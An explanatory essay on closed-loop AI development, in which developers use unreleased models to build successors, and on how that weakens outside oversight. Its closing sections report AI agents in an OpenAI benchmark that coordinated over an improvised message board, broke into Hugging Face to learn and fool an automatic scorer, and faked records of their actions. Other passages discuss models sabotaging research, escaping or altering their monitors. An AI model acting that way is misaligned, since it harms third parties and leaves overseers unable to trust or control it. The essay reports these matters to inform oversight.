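# Closed-loop development of the most capable AI systems and society's ability to oversee and intervene

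## Closed-loop development and the argument about oversight

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They use AI in their own research, including some models that nobody outside the company can use yet. In closed-loop development, a company uses its own unreleased models to help build each new model, and outsiders have no access between one generation and the next. Critics argue that this leaves everyone else with less knowledge of the most capable systems and fewer chances to change what a company does with them. Whether they are right depends partly on how a model gets from a training run to the public.

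### From training to release

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer has a neural network predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts the network according to its errors. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples and feedback to turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Engineers save snapshots of the network throughout training. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request and is useful for research experiments.

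Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Release means making the model available to the public or to selected customers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model named Claude Mythos Preview gives dates for this sequence. Early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so the company for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the card and announced that it would give access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, but only for defensive security work. It did not release the model to the general public, largely because the model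 could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

Outsiders have mostly become involved towards the end of development. Before release, a developer may invite a few organisations to test the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have all done this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources of information that become available on release: user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. None of these depends on the company choosing to disclose anything, and companies often fix problems once they become public. Regulators have also tended to apply their requirements when a product enters the market.

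The model a company uses internally may also differ from the one it later releases. Developers place monitors, filters and access limits around a model to prevent or catch harmful behaviour. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often relax these safeguards for internal use, since the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, while granting permissions that no customer gets. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code or launch a training run. Even a careful study of the public version could therefore miss much of what the internal one can do.

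### One generation through the loop

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, N, in January and gives it to its researchers the same week. They use N to write code for the next training run, propose and run small experiments, generate training data, and grade the answers of early snapshots of its successor, N+1. In May, N+1 is ready and replaces N as research assistant, and work on N+2 begins. If nobody outside the company has had access to N by then, the loop was closed for that generation.

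The company may still release N in June, or it may never release it. If it does, outsiders will study N, perhaps very well, but by then the company will have already used N to help develop N+1, and a system they have not seen will be shaping its research. The internal-external gap is the distance, in time or in capability, between a company's best internal model and its best released one.

Two other terms describe how much of the work the models do. AI research automation means handing AI research and engineering over from people to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn, and it is full when no human work is needed. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Salvaggio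 (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regards the concept as speculative and asks what the "self" refers to. Closed-loop development does not depend on the answer. A company whose unreleased model does a tenth of the engineering is already practising it, though presumably with smaller consequences than one whose model does nearly all of it.

### No outsiders, or no humans

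"The loop is closing" can mean that outsiders are losing access to the development loop or that humans are dropping out of it. Either can happen without the other.

In the six weeks between 24 February and 7 April, Mythos Preview came close to the case in which many people work with a model but none of them are outsiders. Anthropic's employees used the model, reported behaviour that worried them and compared its work with that of the company's own research scientists and engineers, while customers, academics and journalists could not. However, Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, some of them government organisations.

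The opposite case is autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put online in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, it is a 630-line script under a licence that lets anyone use it. An AI agent receives a small training program and a fixed computing budget, typically five minutes per run. It alters the program, trains a model, checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and tries again. Karpathy said the aim was research progress "without any of your own involvement". The loop can run without a human, yet any outsider can read all the code and run it at home. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, an explainer on the project, a human still writes the agent's instructions and designs the evaluation.

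That explainer calls the arrangement "closed-loop" because the score comes back to the agent after each attempt. In control theory, a closed-loop system uses its output as input, as when a thermostat reads the temperature of the room it is heating, while an open-loop system carries out its plan regardless of results. In a forum post, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley (2024) applied this distinction to AI safety. Worley argued that an open-loop AI needs someone else to improve it, which gives a person a chance to apply judgement, and therefore suggested restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that includes a human.

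Worley acknowledged in the post that this line would be hard to draw. No system is perfectly open-loop, because in the physical world a system's outputs affect its inputs. Anyone can build a closed loop by joining two open ones. A system may also look open at one level of description and closed at another. For example, a language model whose parameters never change can still adapt through its memory of earlier text. A closed-loop AI might pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control. Open-loop systems also keep improving, because they are part of a larger loop that includes people, and they can become dangerous that way. Worley still favoured some limit, and guessed that a moratorium might make people 20 per cent safer.

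Defining closure by outsiders' access avoids the first of these difficulties, because it does not matter whether feedback exists somewhere in the system. A version of the third remains. If a developer lends each generation to one contractor for a week under a confidentiality agreement, the loop could be described as either open or closed. Closure to outsiders is therefore a matter of degree, and the useful details are who gets access, for how long, to which version of the model, and what they may say afterwards.

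### Knowing and acting

In the argument about closed loops, oversight means finding out what a developer's systems can do and how the developer uses them, and judging whether that is acceptable. Intervention means changing, delaying or stopping a developer's activity from outside the company. Intervention normally requires some oversight first, because a government cannot object to the use of a model it does not know exists.

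Oversight can exist without the ability to intervene, as Mythos Preview again shows. Outside groups tested the model for risks that included cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. Anthropic also published a system card of more than two hundred pages, although the public could not use the model. That is a lot of oversight by industry standards, but the testers had only an advisory role. Anthropic included their results in its own risk assessment and chose to withhold the model from general sale, which even its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require. If Anthropic had decided to sell the model, the testers would have had no power to stop it.

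### Where the argument came from

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* set out this worry in roughly its current form in January 2025. METR runs pre-release tests itself, so it was criticising a practice it had helped to build. It argued that such tests make sense for products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars or children's toys, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test that takes place after months of internal use is too late to prevent these harms during those months.

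METR thought tests before release were necessary but insufficient. It asked for earlier testing, better internal monitoring and more openness about unreleased models, while granting that secrecy can sometimes help security. It also argued that companies that announce a model only on release have already exposed people to risk without their knowledge, and that the public needs to understand what is coming in order to prepare or have a say.

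Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined internal deployment at length. Apollo Research's accompanying summary, also titled *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), presented the study as the first report of its kind and described a cycle in which internal models help automate research, the research yields a better model, and that model becomes the new automated researcher. According to the study, a company might want this because its researchers are its scarcest and most expensive labour, and whichever company automates them first may pull further ahead. Such a company may gradually release less and keep its best models internal, possibly for as long as they are in use.

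Stix and colleagues particularly feared that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could gain influence over its successors, or that a company could gather great economic and political power without anyone outside noticing. They also admitted that they had little evidence, quoting an international scientific report's remark that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". This lack of evidence is a real weakness in the early literature, much of which relies on reasoning about incentives because the facts that would settle the matter are inside the companies.

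Kwon and Casper added in January 2026 that internal deployment is "upstream" of release, because choices about internal models determine which products the public later gets, and when. By the autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower growth in capabilities. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Amodei also suggested a waiting period, a set time after training when a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. In December, Patel (2026) endorsed the waiting period in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and wanted to make public release a condition of it.

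### The argument in four premises

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers increasingly build their models with the help of unreleased ones, and the internal-external gap will persist or grow.
2. Much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from release.
3. Neither the law nor voluntary disclosure replaces what release would have revealed.
4. Even outsiders who received a warning would have less time, and fewer points at which to act.

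Therefore, as closed-loop development spreads, society's oversight of the most capable systems weakens, and so does its ability to intervene.

The conclusion is that outsiders would know less and could do less than if release had kept pace, though they might still know quite a lot. It does not follow that companies should release everything. Someone could accept all four premises and still prefer that a particular model stay inside the company, because release can put dangerous abilities into many hands.

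Patel supports the first premise mainly with an argument from incentives. When progress speeds up, the same delay before release means a larger capability gap between internal and public models. The delay may also lengthen, because release requires work on filters, interfaces, cloud partnerships and legal questions, which distracts from building the next model. A company may also fear that each release will provoke the public or the government. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described colleagues doubting that the newest internal models could ever be released safely. Neither these incentives nor these doubts are measurements of the gap. It would count against the second half of the premise if the interval between internal use and release held steady or shrank over several generations and the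 capability gap did not widen. The first half would be weaker if researchers got about as much help from the public models as from the internal ones.

The second premise could be tested historically, by checking who made each important discovery about frontier models' dangerous abilities and strange behaviour, and when. If developers and their invited testers had found and published nearly all of these discoveries before release, then release would matter less than Kwon and Casper suppose. The Mythos Preview card is evidence of that sort, since outsiders learned a great deal from it about a model most of them would never use. Leaks count too, and Mills's sources were insiders. This is also a reason to distinguish the two kinds of closure, because employees can still leak information from a loop that excludes outsiders, but a loop without humans would have hardly any employees to do so.

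The third premise concerns disclosure. Amodei has conceded that, in Anthropic's own lengthy reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report need not be complete. Salvaggio describes how Anthropic commissioned METR to assess how far AI had accelerated the company's work, then redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors. Some laws now cover internal models, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what developers should report. The premise would fail if regulators or embedded evaluators regularly learned important facts about unreleased models, in enough detail to check the developer's account, and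 were free to pass on what the public needed to know.

The fourth premise concerns timing. A release has a date and requires the cooperation of cloud providers and customers, any of whom can object. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems change continuously, so there may be no obvious moment to intervene. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, adds that there is no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, so people might dispute even a clear warning. The premise would be weaker if outsiders had halted or changed the internal use of a model before its successor was ready, or if each generation still took long enough to build for a legislature or court to respond in time. Developers' dependence on outside supplies of chips and electricity would also weaken it, if governments could cut off those supplies quickly and knew when to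 do so.

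## How much AI research unreleased models already do

Premise 1 is that developers increasingly use unreleased models to help build new ones, and that the gap between internal and released models will persist or grow. There is now a good deal of evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and very little of it distinguishes the contribution of unreleased models from that of released ones.

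### The work the models do

AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic says its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its production codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This figure measures only who wrote the code. It counts a line that Claude wrote to an engineer's exact specification the same as one it wrote while following up its own idea, and it excludes the hours people spend choosing experiments or arguing about results.

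Anthropic also reports how long a task a model can handle alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder, the company's figures are about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest its existing tasks could measure. Such tests need tasks that someone can mark as done or not done, which excludes a lot of research.

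### From lines of code to research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what that implies for research. Kwa (2026) started from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic model in which output is the product of two inputs, each raised to the power of its share of the worker's time. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and they now produce eight times as much code but the same amount of everything else, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

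That result depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. If it mostly cannot, researchers would have moved their spare hours from coding to other work, so writing eight times as much code implies that coding became about 23 times faster per hour, and total output rises by a factor of 2.75. If it mostly can, they would now spend nearly all their time coding, so an hourly speed-up of about 4 times would explain the extra code, and total output rises by a factor of 3.1. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

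The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has been inflated by a factor in the middle of that range, the gain in research output drops to about 2x. Researchers may also be writing unnecessary tools, or writing code because it has become fun. Kwa allowed for all this and made a central guess of 2.5x, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

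Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's research as a whole has sped up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa used researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would speed up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. They would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double the overall pace. This may be why Anthropic said in April that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling even though its staff were producing several times as much code.

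Surveys of staff give higher numbers, but there are good reasons to discount them. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median employee claimed to produce four times as much with AI as without it. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median estimates were that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier trial, in which developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that a staff survey in the report was little evidence of the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

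### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured the pace of progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on computing power, headcount and AI use, along with test scores for both released and unreleased models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or the unreleased models.

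METR's main measure was based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining the results of 37 benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can compare models from different years. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, probably from a larger set of internal tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

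Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

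A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Claude could manage only four-minute tasks then, so human researchers can evidently nearly double the pace with a good idea of their own. METR measured its doubling against a baseline that starts in March 2024, so it comes on top of the earlier speed-up. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the new acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

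The 80 per cent figure is the most important one for the premise and the hardest for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. I would not put much weight on the exact percentage, and METR does not seem to either.

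Anthropic's public estimate was close to METR's, but its wording gave a different impression. In August the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had made a doubling one of its tests for dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says that those models might already have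 crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that by November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. That same day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also cited a finding by the Institute that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months. People still direct the research, so Burnham presumably meant that AI was doing more of it. Without a figure, the remark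 adds little to METR's estimate of the size of the effect.

### What people still do

Research by Anthropic in 2025 found that its employees used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, usually with active supervision. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The models have improved a great deal since, but employees still use them for more work than they can fully delegate.

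People still contribute largely judgement. In the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic said the speed-up was mainly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. The AI Security Institute likewise describes people choosing which ideas and results to pursue. People's advantage in judgement may be shrinking. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's later figures, describes Claude as approaching human-level research judgement.

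Experts disagree about how long people will keep this role. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a July 2025 workshop whose participants disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. CSET tried to identify the assumptions behind the disagreement and the evidence that might resolve it. Premise 1 requires only that AI's contribution be substantial and growing, which the evidence from Anthropic supports. It does not depend on whether automation would lead to runaway progress.

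There is much less evidence for other developers. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outsider's guess that Anthropic gets a larger engineering speed-up than OpenAI, and that OpenAI gets a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. If that is right, METR's result describes the company with the largest speed-up of the three.

None of this shows how much of the help comes from unreleased models, either. Kwa's quarterly figures hint that Mythos Preview contributed. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview arrived, and 8 times in the second. But most staff didn't get Mythos Preview until 24 February, more than halfway through the first quarter, so it is unlikely to account for the whole jump. A developer could measure how much unreleased models help by restricting some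 research teams to public models for a month and comparing their results with everyone else's.

### Measuring the internal-external gap

Without such an experiment, the gap in scores between internal and public models gives some idea of how much better the unreleased models are. Brinton estimated this gap in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* (24 November 2026), using a chart in METR's study that shows AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots. METR dated the snapshots by when most employees could use them. Brinton averaged the daily difference between internal and publicly available capability from late February to late September and got about 5 index points. The average ranges from 4.5 to 5.4 depending on assumptions such as whether to count a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable.

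The estimate covers one company over seven months, starting with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unusually decided to withhold. A small research team may have had each model before most employees did, which would make the true gap larger. The estimate is also an average, so it cannot test the premise that the gap was growing.

Index scores are also noisy. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 on its own index, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4, a range wider than Brinton's whole gap. Anthropic's version may be more precise if it uses more tests, but even a precise score would leave out the looser safeguards and wider permissions that internal models often have. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica warns that the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

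The delay between internal use and public release can stay the same while the difference in capability grows. Suppose a company's models gain 12 index points a year and each reaches the public 90 days after staff start using it. The internal model is then about 3 points ahead of the public one. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay puts it about 6 points ahead.

| Progress per year | Delay before release | Internal lead |
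|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 90 days | about 3 points |
| 24 points | 90 days | about 6 points |
| 24 points | 45 days | about 3 points |
| 24 points | 180 days | about 12 points |

These rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A company that doubles its pace must halve its release delay to keep the public as close behind as before. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, then since late 2025 the company would have had to release its models in half the time to keep the gap in points from widening. A 6-point gap is hard to interpret, because a gain of that size may bring a dangerous new ability at one level and only better spreadsheet work at another.

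### Why companies might hold models back

Whether the delay grows depends largely on what a company gains from release. Besides the work of release and the fear of public reaction, Patel points to the reward for reaching superintelligence first. A company that expects to get there first may see far more long-term revenue in doing so than in selling a little more of its current model, and it would have less reason to polish that model for customers. Patel notes that an AI that helps with research at Anthropic does not need to be good at designing slides.

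Researchers had raised similar points a year earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at frontier developers. One question was whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. The most common reason for expecting them not to, given in twelve interviews, was that release would help competitors. Ten participants raised the shortage of computing power, since chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, a return few paying customers could match. Six mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would copy a public model by training on its answers.

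Companies also have financial reasons to release their best models. Participants discussed the need for revenue and investment in ten interviews. A start-up founder argued that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive and the companies must keep raising billions of dollars by showing growth. A company that withholds its best model may lose customers to a rival that releases its own. Shareholders in a listed company will want sales too, and Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public. Some participants thought that staff would leak or boast about what they had built, and others expected the government to step in.

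A company needs revenue to satisfy its investors, but it does not have to earn that revenue by selling its best model. One doctoral student predicted that developers would keep their strongest models private and use them to train cheaper ones for customers. Revenue could then keep growing even as the gap between internal and public models widened, as long as no competitor offered the public anything better. Competition therefore limits the gap more than the need for revenue does, but its effect weakens if one company pulls well ahead or if all the leading companies withhold their best models at the same time.

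Field and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Opinion was more divided among the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected these models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers, with some predicting that companies would differ. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some of whom they found through publications on self-improving AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

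Anthropic's conduct since then doesn't fully fit either camp. It withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in April but later released Fable, and Brinton's figures show publicly available models a few points behind unreleased ones for most of the year.

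## What outsiders cannot see when models stay inside the company

A lead of a few index points indicates how much better an unreleased model does on benchmarks, but not how it behaves. Premise 2 is that outsiders learn much of what they know about frontier models through release, from users, independent researchers, customers, rivals, the press and the documents a company publishes with a model. They get only some of this information when the model stays internal.

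### What release reveals

Large numbers of users find rare faults. Suppose a model does something alarming once in every million conversations. A product with 50 million conversations a day will produce the fault about 50 times a day, and some users will post screenshots. Five hundred researchers who each hold 20 conversations a day will see it about once every hundred days. If the model stays internal, outsiders can't learn about its faults from public use. Only staff are in a position to notice them, and there may not be many such staff. OpenAI has described a research model that only a small number of its employees used. Stix and colleagues expected companies to discover many faults in internal models by running into them at work rather than by testing for them beforehand.

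Public access can also expose things a company did on purpose. Stix and colleagues mention Grok 3, xAI's public chatbot. Early in 2025, reports emerged that its hidden instructions included one to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer appeared to confirm this. Anyone could question Grok 3 and look for signs of such an instruction. Outsiders could not do the same if an employee instructed an internal model to favour that employee's interests.

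When a model stays inside the company, only outside researchers the company invites can study it, and only in the ways the company allows. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by two OpenAI models on another company. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, so the investigators could run it themselves. They could not query the other, an internal research model, and had to work from records of what it had done. OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the attack, even for its own researchers. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means that no outside scientist can repeat or extend the work.

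Customers and rivals test a released model for their own reasons and have little interest in flattering its developer. Customers can also discover a model's limitations by accident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse a cyberattack using leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and publicly reported what had happened. An internal model has no customers to make such discoveries, and rivals can only guess what it can do.

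Reporters can try a released model and interview its users. They can still cover an internal model, but they need sources inside the company, and readers usually cannot check what those sources say.

When a model stays inside the company, it is documented only if the company chooses to do so. Developers normally publish test results when they release a model or shortly afterwards, and Stix and colleagues found it unclear whether companies even ran the same tests on internal systems. Anthropic did document Mythos Preview, but without a launch there is no customary deadline for doing so.

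When a company eventually releases a model, outsiders get all this information, but late. Stix and colleagues give a few examples from before 2025. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it available. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. A six-month delay matters more when a company replaces its internal models every few months.

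### Why tests of the public version can miss the internal one

A published test result describes one version of a model in one set-up. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters on 29 September that companies' published evaluations may not have reflected how they used their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan also said internal models had not necessarily had much safety testing and developers had not always put internal safeguards in place. Chan thought this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

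Switching off the filters that block hacking made sense, because a test of hacking ability is meant to measure the most a model can do, which the filters would hide. These incidents are therefore evidence about test environments and do not show that the assistants employees use every day run without protection. OpenAI was already checking the written reasoning of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour, but it had paid less attention to research workloads, including tests. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

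A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the instructions and tools it is given. In preliminary experiments after that attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assigned task. The rate with the instructions and tools of Codex, OpenAI's public coding product, was less than 1 per cent of the rate with the sparse instructions that OpenAI gives research models. If that figure holds up, someone testing the model in Codex could measure its behaviour there accurately and still learn little about the risk inside the company.

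Stix and colleagues gave two reasons to expect weaker safeguards on internal models: safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company risks more of its reputation with customers than with its own staff. But an internal model can damage the company's own infrastructure, which gives managers a selfish reason to be careful. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility extends to its own use of models.

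An internal model's permissions can also differ from those of the public version. Stix and colleagues suggested that an internal model might be able to read and change the company's private code, put the changes into effect without a person's approval, and even alter the system that monitors it. These possibilities were conjecture in 2025. A test of the public version could show that the model writes good code, but not what it would do with those permissions.

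It is also hard to say which model an outsider should test. A released model has a name and a launch date, while employees may use several snapshots and retrained variants of an internal one. Even the developer can lose track of these versions, and an outside tester is unlikely to keep a better list. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

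A model's behaviour can also change during training. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from part of one training run and found that the model had probed off-limits infrastructure more often as the run went on. A test early in that run would have made the model look safer than it became.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. AI agents taking the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's disclosure and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) let readers compare what people knew inside and outside the company.

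| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No public information |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | No public information |
| 5–7 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal server. They rebuild it and resume testing | The maker of the server software learns of a flaw in it |
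| 11–13 July | Staff do not yet know about the attack | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents but does not know which model they used |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, staff find Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | Hugging Face learns that OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
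| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public learns whose models they were |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but couldn't tell who was behind it. In its disclosure, the company considered that someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or run a freely downloadable model without restrictions. It did not raise the possibility that the model was available only to its developer.

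OpenAI had the missing information but had not made the connection. Its staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI acted quickly, telling Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

The earlier delay was much longer, with eight weeks between the first sighting in May and the public announcement. Secrecy explains only part of this, because the warnings had not reached the right people inside OpenAI either. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. Even an outsider with full access to those leaders would not have learned about the board from them.

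The public learned about the incident in stages after 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first account, and that another company, Modal Labs, had come forward. The agents had also got into a system belonging to one of Modal's customers. The warning signs in May and June received wide attention only in late August, through coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the same day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident and the outside researchers published 91.

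### What the outside investigators added

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had reported in July that they did it to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and did it anyway. Hiding the solutions would not deter an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

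At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI to read most of it. They caught some of the AI's mistakes only much later.

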